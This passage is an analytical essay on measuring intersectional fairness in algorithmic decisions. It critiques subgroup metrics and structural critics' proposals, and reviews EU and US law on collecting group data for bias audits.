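| Single-axis | A gap by one attribute only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiple | Gaps by both attributes, no interaction | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Intersectional | An interaction, no gap by either attribute | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Compounded | Both gaps and an interaction | 1 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

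Kanubala and Valera applied four metrics to the loan decisions. Demographic disparity and slift, a form of differential fairness, compare the best- and worst-treated subgroups. Elift compares each subgroup with the overall rate, and subgroup unfairness weights that gap by the subgroup's size. The scores were lowest for the unbiased dataset and rose, in order, for the datasets with single-axis, intersectional, multiple and compounded bias. They conclude that the metrics respond more strongly to additive bias than to interactions, and often fail to detect discrimination that is uniquely intersectional.

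The design does not support all of this. The program codes gender as 1 for women and 0 for men, and race as 1 for Black people and 0 for white people, so the product of the two is 1 only for Black women. A coefficient on the product therefore changes the treatment of Black women alone, which also changes the averages for all women and all Black people. The first row below shows this with invented approval rates and equal-sized groups.

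| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Gender gap | Race gap | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Black women treated worse | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20 points | 20 points | −40 points |
| No gap by either attribute | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 0 | 0 | −40 points |

As the paper describes it, the intersectional dataset meets the definition of compounded discrimination. If the groups are the same size, a lender would have to treat Black women exactly as it treats white men to meet the paper's definition of intersectional discrimination. This resembles the fairness gerrymandering example, in which a classifier accepted only Black men and white women. The definition would exclude the *Parris* case, where only older gay employees lost out, because their losses also lowered the average for gay employees overall.

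Kanubala and Valera could fix the definition by requiring that white women and Black men do as well as white men. This would match their explanation that neither attribute has an effect by itself, but it would make white men the standard of comparison. If Black women were the standard, then at the same rates, being white would raise a woman's chances by 40 points and being a man would raise a Black person's chances by 40 points, so each attribute would have an effect by itself.

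The multiple dataset may not fit its definition either. The definition requires effects on approval rates to add up, but the dataset instead adds coefficients inside a formula that turns them into decisions. A dataset with no interaction in its formula can therefore still have one in its approval rates. In the hiring example, adding the effects in log odds predicts a rate of 16% for Black women, six points above the 10% predicted by adding the effects on the rates themselves.

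Nor did the experiment hold the amount of discrimination constant. A fair comparison would give the worst-treated group the same approval rate in both datasets, as in this invented example with four equal groups:

| | Additive | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 60% | 60% |
| White women and Black men | 40% each | 60% each |
| Black women | 20% | 20% |
| Demographic disparity | 0.67 | 0.67 |
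| Slift | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Elift | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Subgroup unfairness | 0.050 | 0.075 |

Two metrics give the same score in both cases, and the other two give a higher score in the interactive case. So these metrics do not always respond more to additive bias. The ranking in the experiment may reflect the total disadvantage in each dataset, since gender and race also affect applicants' education and income in the program.

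Kanubala and Valera rescaled each metric so that its scores across the datasets ran from 0 to 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

Rescaling keeps the datasets in the same order, so the multiple dataset still scored above the intersectional one in this simulation. But the lowest score always becomes 0, however high it was. For example, raw scores of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 would become 0, 0.5 and 1. The near-zero scores for the unbiased dataset are therefore poor evidence for the paper's conclusion that the metrics do not raise false alarms. Kanubala and Valera also generated each dataset only once, so the results do not show how much the scores would vary by chance.

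In another test, they gradually strengthened the interaction, and every metric's score rose. The metrics can therefore detect the harm even when it comes from the product term alone. Kanubala and Valera are right that we cannot identify its source from the scores. The invented table shows this without a simulation, because a demographic disparity of 0.67 is consistent with both columns.

The right fix depends on the source of the disparity. In the additive column, the lender should look for practices that hurt women in general and Black people in general. In the interactive column, it should look for something that happens only to Black women. If an auditor publishes all four approval rates, readers can see the difference and calculate an interaction on any scale. Kanubala and Valera recommend also using causal methods to separate direct, indirect and interaction effects, though any such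 analysis requires contested choices about causal paths.

### Swapping the labels

A fairness score alone also does not show which group was treated badly. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) observe in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* that common metrics would not change if someone swapped the labels "Black Female" and "White Male". They find this surprising for measures of intersectional fairness, given the history of oppression behind those labels.

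In the hiring example, a swap would give Black women a hiring rate of 60% and white men 15%. The ratio between the best- and worst-treated groups would still be four to one. The interaction would also stay the same, since 15 − 40 − 30 + 60 and 60 − 40 − 30 + 15 both equal 5. A metric that isolated the interaction, as Kanubala and Valera want, would therefore also fail to detect the swap.

Because the metric doesn't account for which groups society has oppressed, auditors can use it without first agreeing on that question, and it can reveal harm to a group nobody expected. The bar exam model treated Black men worst, and some language models favour women's names over men's. A metric that measured only harm to Black women would have missed both. American employment law also protects white men from discrimination, so a company that ignored a gap at their expense could break the law.

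But the two situations differ morally, because a Black woman whom one employer rejects unfairly is more likely to meet similar treatment from other employers, landlords and banks. Wang and colleagues are concerned that such treatment accumulates, and propose checking whether a model ranks groups in the same order as existing inequalities do. They tested this on Californian census data, training models to predict income for Black and white men and women. For each group, they measured the true positive rate, which is the share of people with the favourable outcome whom the model correctly identified, and ranked the four groups from 1 (highest) to 4. The table shows results for the ordinary model and three of the five fairness methods they tried.

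| Method | Largest gap in true positive rates | Average rank of the group with the lowest base rate | Average rank of the group with the highest base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 13.9 points | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Reweighting | 2.8 points | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Foulds and colleagues' method | 4.7 points | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Kearns and colleagues' method | 6.7 points | 4.0 | 1.0 |

All three methods shrank the gap, but the group with the highest initial base rate still ranked above the group with the lowest. Kearns and colleagues' method left the order of the groups unchanged. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have seen a large improvement and missed that the same group was still at the bottom.

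In a test with more subgroups, the best method depended on the measure. Kearns and colleagues' method had the smallest gap, but reweighting followed the existing order least closely. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting ranks alongside the usual metrics and letting someone who knows how the model will be used weigh the two.

This division of labour is sensible. Ignoring the labels helps an auditor search for gaps across everyone, but it is a mistake to then treat two equal scores as equally serious without checking which group is worse off. Counting every gap equally, whatever the group's history, is defensible, but it is a judgment about justice, as is giving more weight to a gap that adds to an old disadvantage.

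## What structural critics say metrics omit, and what they propose

An audit can take some account of history by checking whether a model ranks groups in the same order as existing inequalities, but this check does not explain how those inequalities arose. Structural critics think the explanation matters most. They study the laws, institutions and habits that keep disadvantaging some groups even when most of the people involved mean well. Kong makes three arguments against defining intersectional fairness as equal rates across subgroups. Each identifies a weakness in that definition, but none shows that auditors should stop comparing subgroups.

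### Attributes and oppression

The first argument is that metrics track attributes, such as race and gender, while intersectionality is mainly about oppression, such as racism and sexism. For example, the face analysis software in *Gender Shades* had high error rates for darker-skinned women, perhaps because the training data included too few photographs of them, but Kong asks what caused the shortage. The low-paid online workers who collect such images may think of white men as typical humans, and engineering teams with few Black women may not notice the gap. Blaming the workers would miss part of the problem, because their clients can ban them for ignoring instructions. A developer could equalise the error rates without changing any of these conditions.

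Kong also imagines a company whose algorithm predicts which applicants will succeed, defined as staying at least four years and winning at least one promotion. The company has rarely promoted Asian women, and many have left, so an algorithm trained on its records learns to prefer white men.

Suppose 500 white men and 100 Asian women apply for 120 jobs at a company, and its hiring algorithm picks 110 of the men and 10 of the women. Within four years, the company promotes 40% of the white men it hires but 10% of the Asian women. The company could hire 20% of each group, raise Asian women's promotion rate to 40%, or do both.

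| | Asian women hired | Asian women promoted |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 1 |
| Equal hiring rates | 20 | 2 |
| Equal promotion rates | 10 | 4 |
| Both | 20 | 8 |

An auditor who looked only at the algorithm would approve the second row, where 18 of the 20 women still go without promotion. Changing how managers promote people has a larger effect and improves the records that will train the next model. But the company would probably find the problem by comparing promotion rates across subgroups, such as Asian women and white men. The argument is therefore stronger against auditors who examine only the algorithm than against counting.

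### Choosing which groups to count

Kong's second argument is that subgroup metrics face a dilemma. If auditors include every attribute that might matter, the groups keep shrinking until each contains one person, and equal treatment of individuals no longer has much to do with racism or sexism. If auditors stop earlier, their choice of groups is arbitrary. Counting only groups with enough data leaves out people whom oppression has kept out of the data. Counting only legally protected groups leaves out people the law does not yet protect, as it long failed to protect gay people.

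In the imagined company, most Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees succeeded, while few Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees did. Kong asks whether the second group also needs protection or the difference is a coincidence.

"Arbitrary" seems too strong here, because an auditor can look for reasons to choose one grouping over another, even if people dispute those reasons. A US work visa often depends on the employer that sponsored it, so some visa holders may stay for four years because leaving would put their right to remain in the country at risk. If so, the auditor has good reason to examine visa status, and the company has good reason to stop treating long service as a sign of ability. Unless someone finds a similar explanation for the universities, the auditor has less reason to split the groups by coast.

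The same paper gives another example that is harder to answer. The design scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary, describes airport body scanners that require an officer to press a "male" or "female" button. Costanza-Chock's body can trigger an alarm whichever button the officer presses. An audit that compared false alarms for men and women would not show this, however many travellers it covered, because the scanner has no category for nonbinary people. Auditors could add one, but only after someone noticed it was missing.

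### The regress argument and a reply

Some philosophers and legal scholars argue that the dilemma is also a problem for intersectionality. The legal scholar Nancy Ehrenreich worried in 2002 that identity groups would keep splitting until only individuals remained, which would make it impossible to criticise the treatment of any group.

Kong (2022), in *Intersectional Feminist Theory as a Non-Ideal Theory*, replies that the objection treats an identity as a fixed unit that can be added to others. What it means to be Asian in the United States changes with circumstances, such as the rise in anti-Asian racism during the COVID-19 pandemic. People can also change it themselves, as Asian and Black feminists do when they build alliances. This reply works well for political movements, whose members can find common ground despite their differences, but it is less helpful to an auditor, who has to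 assign each person to a fixed category.

Gasdaglis and Madva, in *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*, take the regress more seriously and show that it could help employers defend themselves in court. Suppose twelve Asian American women allege race-based sexual harassment. If every difference in identity changes the nature of discrimination, the employer can argue that a middle-class Vietnamese American woman and a working-class Chinese American woman did not suffer the same wrong, so the twelve cannot sue as a group. The regress continues even within one person's life, because the same woman may face different treatment when she is young or old, employed or unemployed.

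They propose treating intersectionality as a regulative ideal rather than a general theory about which groups exist. The idea comes from Immanuel Kant, who thought that scientists should look for laws that unify nature without assuming that nature is unified. Similarly, researchers should treat social categories as if each might affect the others, with the aim of revealing and resisting injustice, and use evidence to determine whether two categories do affect each other in a particular case. The legal scholar Mari Matsuda's advice to "ask the other question" is a practical version of this. For example, someone who sees something racist should ask whether sexism is involved too.

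An experiment by the sociologist David Pedulla shows why researchers need evidence about how disadvantages combine. Participants recommended starting salaries for applicants to a management job in a shop. The applicants' names suggested that they were Black or white, and some had led a gay student group. Participants recommended less for a straight Black man or a gay white man than for a straight white man, but not for a gay Black man. A researcher who assumed that disadvantages always add up would have predicted the lowest salary for the gay Black man.

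This reply deals with the regress as a theoretical problem, because a rule to keep asking questions does not imply that every combination of attributes matters. Gasdaglis and Madva's second aim, resisting injustice, gives auditors some idea of where to look first. But an auditor with a limited budget still has to stop somewhere, and people who disagree about where injustice is will want to stop in different places.

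### Fairness beyond distribution

The third argument is that parity metrics treat fairness as equal distribution. Kong draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who thought that a theory of justice should start with domination and oppression. Young objected that focusing on who gets what hides the institutions that produce the distribution. She also thought that an opportunity is something a person is able to do, not a thing someone can hand out. Both objections apply to the imagined company, which could offer jobs to Asian women and white men at equal rates but would not give them equal opportunities if only the men had a good chance of promotion.

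Kong adds that equal selection rates can produce the wrong distribution. In a 2018 survey, 1.1% of people with philosophy PhDs in the United States were Black, compared with 13.4% of the population. If 30 white men and three Black women apply to a graduate programme and it admits a third of each group, it takes ten white men and one Black woman, which reproduces the imbalance among applicants. Kong suggests that the programme might instead admit two or all three of the women.

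A defender of metrics could reply that the example shows a bad choice of comparison group. The equal rates cover only people who applied, although the field's culture may have discouraged others. Comparing admissions with all qualified graduates would reveal a larger gap, just as comparing General Motors' workforce with the population of St. Louis did. However, a better comparison would not establish how to close the gap. Admitting all three women would still make them only three of 13 new students, so the programme would also have to find out why so few applied. A US university would also face a legal obstacle, since in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) the Supreme Court ruled against admissions that favour applicants because of their race.

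Some harms don't come from a decision, so an auditor has no decision rates to equalise. When the scholar Safiya Noble searched Google for "black girls", most of the results were pornographic. Nobody was denied a job or a loan, but the results were degrading. An auditor could count degrading results, but would first need to understand what makes them degrading. Google changed the results after they attracted public attention.

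### Privilege, blame and repair

Mirsch and colleagues summarise Anna Lauren Hoffmann's *Where Fairness Fails* (2019), which argues that equal error rates can hide unequal harm. For example, a wrongly refused loan may inconvenience a wealthy applicant but ruin a poor one. Hoffmann also criticises fairness research for concentrating on disadvantage and leaving privilege unexamined.

American earnings show what a focus on privilege might add. The first column below gives 2013 figures from Gasdaglis and Madva for each group's pay as a percentage of white men's. The second converts them to percentages of Black women's pay.

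| | White men's pay = 100 | Black women's pay = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 64 | 100 |
| Black men | 75 | 117 |
| White women | 78 | 122 |
| White men | 100 | 156 |

In the second column, Black men earn 17 points more than Black women, and white women earn 22 points more. If these advantages added up, white men would earn 39 points more than Black women, but they earn 56 points more. In research that Gasdaglis and Madva cite, this is called a magnifying effect of privilege. They attribute much of it to family roles, because married white mothers in better-off households work outside the home less often than other married women. Using a different baseline for the same pay data may lead a researcher to ask why white men earn so much more, as well as why others earn less.

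Hoffmann's other main criticism is of what the legal scholar Alan Freeman called the "perpetrator perspective", which reduces discrimination to misconduct by particular people. An employer with this view might delete names from applications to stop prejudiced recruiters from discriminating, and consider the problem solved. Deleting names could be worth doing, but it would not change a promotion system that holds back Asian women.

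In *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021), Davis, Williams and Yang argue for systems that help redress past harm. They think most fairness work assumes that society would reward merit once developers removed the bias. The company in the example could act on their proposal by inviting back women who left after it passed them over for promotion. This would compensate the women for what the company did to them. A broader programme for all Asian applicants would be harder to justify to other applicants, who might ask why they should lose out because of the company's mistakes.

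### What 30 papers on intersectional fairness discuss

Ovalle and colleagues examined how far fairness researchers had taken up these concerns. They searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning", found 75 relevant papers, and kept 30 published in artificial intelligence journals, conferences and books. For each of Collins and Bilge's six themes, they wrote three or four yes-or-no questions, such as "Do the authors mention power?" A paper counted as addressing a theme if it answered at least one of that theme's questions, even implicitly.

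| Theme | Papers that addressed it |
|---|---|
| Complexity | 97% |
| Social inequality | 83% |
| Social justice | 83% |
| Relationality | 60% |
| Social context | 57% |
| Social power | 53% |

These figures probably overstate how seriously the papers treated each theme, because a paper needed to answer only one question to be counted. When Ovalle and colleagues counted only papers that answered at least three, the share addressing relationality fell from 60% to 7%. One paper mentioned power only in its abstract. Another approached intersectional fairness by joining the ethnicity and marital status columns into one variable.

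Three people coded 11 of the papers and agreed 83% of the time on average, but some of the other 19 had only one coder. Of the 22 papers that cited scholarship on intersectionality, 64% addressed power, compared with 25% of the other eight. With so few papers, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The review is good evidence that the papers it found often neglected power, but weaker evidence that reading more theory would change this. Kong's paper was among those that did not state their social context.

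### Decision rules, evidence and the critics' own numbers

An employer who accepts the structural critique still doesn't know how large a gap is too large. Mirsch and colleagues answer that intersectionality is too complex for a fixed procedure, and that their proposals are minimum requirements, not a checklist. A metric is not a complete rule either, because someone has to choose the groups and the threshold. But once people have agreed on a metric, two auditors with the same data will usually reach the same verdict. Structural analysts may disagree, which is a serious drawback for a regulator who has to treat companies consistently.

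The critique can also be hard to test. If unequal rates reveal oppression and equal rates may hide it, no set of rates could count against the claim that a system is oppressive. The best answer is to break that claim into smaller ones. In the example, one such claim is that managers undervalue Asian women's work. To test it, the company could remove the names from samples of work and have outsiders rate them. Lower ratings for the women's work would then count against the claim, although the women might also have had worse assignments or less training. Gasdaglis and Madva's ideal can be tested by whether researchers who follow it find injustices that others miss, since an ideal is not itself true or false.

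Another objection is that structural critics rely on the group statistics they criticise. Kong cites error rates for Black women, the share of philosophy PhDs who are Black, and mortgage refusal rates, which were 18.4% for Black applicants and 8.8% for white applicants in 2017. Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that they supported their critique with numbers partly to get it published.

Structural critics see some value in statistics. Kong calls equal rates across subgroups a step forward but objects to treating them as the definition of fairness. A gap in rates can be good evidence of a problem even if closing it would not fully solve the problem.

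### Three proposals

Ben Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) argues that if conflicts between fairness metrics force any algorithm to violate at least one reasonable principle of fairness, researchers should change their method. The usual method, which Green calls formal fairness, treats a decision as a fair contest in which everyone faces the same standard and only their characteristics at that moment count. Substantive fairness also considers the conditions that shaped those characteristics and how the decision will affect people afterwards.

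Mirsch and colleagues combine this idea with intersectional feminism in ten desiderata, or things they consider essential:

1. Question the assumption that a decision process is neutral.
2. State the social position of the people who design the system.
3. Name racism, sexism and other forms of oppression instead of referring only to "bias".
4. Question what the social categories mean.
5. Do not rank forms of oppression.
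6. Map who holds power over the system and the people it affects.
7. Expect small technical changes to affect groups differently.
8. Match the system's purpose to its context and effects.
9. Examine privilege as well as disadvantage.
10. Look for ways in which the system could reduce injustice.

The fifth is hard to follow on a limited budget. Mirsch and colleagues recommend starting with the people whom existing data most neglect, without implying that their oppression is more fundamental. This still requires deciding who those people are and making others wait.

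Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, give more practical advice. They searched two AI ethics conferences and found 268 papers that mentioned intersectionality. They chose 63 that took a broad view of it, extracted 206 recommendations and grouped them into five themes: working with other disciplines, reflecting on the team's own position, sharing control with affected communities, analysing power, and being critical of data and metrics. They also urge developers to ask a "zero question", which is whether AI suits the problem at all.

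They discussed drafts with 27 people at a Dutch research institute, including data scientists, lawyers and managers. Participants said that developers often have little power to question a project's goal, and that some funders require a solution that uses artificial intelligence. Others worried about making mistakes. One asked, "There can be so many intersections. How do you check all of them?"

The proposals overlap, but each would change the work of a hiring team in a different way.

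| Proposal | What the team would do differently | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Study promotion and working conditions as well as hiring rates | Which conditions to change first |
| Mirsch and colleagues | Question the label and the categories, and consider not deploying the system | What to do when the desiderata conflict |
| Vethman and colleagues | Bring in social scientists and paid community representatives from the start | Who decides when they disagree with managers |

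### One hiring system, start to finish

A team that followed all three proposals would first ask why the company wanted an algorithm. If managers wanted to keep more of their good staff, the team would interview Asian women who had left. It might learn that managers gave them routine work and then refused to promote them for lack of experience. The company could then change how it assigned work without building any software.

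If the team still wanted an algorithm, it would next examine the label. "Stayed four years and won a promotion" partly measures managers' decisions and visa rules. A test of job-related tasks might be better, though the team would have to check what the tasks rewarded. Mirsch and colleagues point out that some applicants have learned to resolve conflicts by caring for relatives or coping with racism, but may not describe this as a skill, and employers may not recognise it as one.

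The team would let staff describe their own identities before settling on categories, since "Asian women" covers people with very different histories. Vethman and colleagues recommend paying community members for their time and agreeing early about how much control they will have. The team would also record objections that did not prevail and give rejected applicants a safe way to complain, perhaps anonymously as a group, since one applicant may be afraid to complain alone.

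Only then would the team compare selection and error rates for subgroups. Mirsch and colleagues would also have the team check whether the system overestimates privileged applicants. Suppose the system predicted that 60% of the white men it recommended would do well, but only 40% did. The team would miss this overestimate if it looked only for qualified women whom the system had rejected.

The last decision is whether to use the system. Mirsch and colleagues argue that it must not be used when the foreseeable harm comes mainly from conditions it cannot change. If the company refused to reform its promotions, even a system with equal hiring rates would mostly place Asian women in jobs with poor prospects. The same harm would occur if human recruiters hired them, so the team should compare the algorithm with the recruiters it would replace. Rejecting the algorithm might prevent it from applying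 the company's past preferences to every application, but it would not make the recruiters fair, as Amsterdam found with its caseworkers.

### Evidence that the proposals work

Neither of the two 2025 papers tests whether its recommendations improve people's lives. Mirsch and colleagues call for feasibility studies and real cases, and concede that their recommendations are often complex and costly to follow. Vethman and colleagues held a workshop to test whether professionals found the advice usable. The participants all worked at one institute and chose to attend, and the researchers did not ask communities harmed by algorithms to evaluate the recommendations.

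The evidence that these problems exist is stronger than the evidence that the proposed solutions work. Mirsch and colleagues describe a labour market programme that allocated its places fairly by the chosen criteria but did not reduce unemployment, because the model had underestimated women's risk of long-term unemployment. Other researchers have worked with activists to build software for tracking killings of women. This shows that affected people can help design a system, but not that a company would accept their decisions when those decisions cost money.

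Participation was weak in Amsterdam's Smart Check, where benefit recipients could influence the variables but not the decision to build the system. A better test of participation would have some branches of a company share control with staff while similar branches used only fairness metrics. Researchers could then compare pay, promotion and complaints after several years.

### Whether the law allows the group data

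Structural critics want to know more about people than their race and sex, so their proposals may need more sensitive data than an ordinary audit does. The European Union and the United States regulate such data very differently.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids organisations to process data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation, with limited exceptions. Sex and age do not have this special protection. The AI Act adds an exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include most hiring software. They may use the specially protected data to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough and they follow safeguards such as deleting the data afterwards. This permits a subgroup audit but does not oblige anyone to ask applicants for their ethnicity. A wider study of why some employees leave might need a different legal basis, such as explicit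 consent, but employees may not feel free to refuse their employer.

American law has no comparable general ban. Under Title VII, workers can challenge a hiring practice that disproportionately excludes a group, and the employer must then justify it, so employers have a reason to monitor their results. Federal guidelines issued in 1978 directed them to keep records by race and sex. In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but workers can still sue.

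Since 2023, New York City has required employers that rely heavily on automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit covering race, sex and their combinations. Auditors may leave a group out of the main comparison if it makes up less than 2% of the data, which gives the smallest groups less protection, but they must still report the group's size and results.

Collecting group data does not give an employer permission to use it in hiring decisions. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cutoffs, because of race or sex. This rules out separate cutoffs, one of the simplest technical corrections, but does not prevent the company from reforming its promotions.

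Courts have also become more open to intersectional claims since *DeGraffenreid*. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), a US appeals court held that an employer can discriminate against Black women even if it treats Black men and white women fairly. California's civil rights laws have expressly protected combinations of characteristics since 2025.

In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Parris* that a combination of grounds could not establish discrimination if neither ground did so alone. The EU's 2023 directive on pay transparency recognises discrimination based on sex combined with another protected ground, such as ethnicity, and gave member states until June 2026 to write this into national law. But it does not require employers to collect data on any ground except sex. A woman who suspects that her employer underpays ethnic minority women can bring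 a claim, but the employer may have no records that show the pattern.
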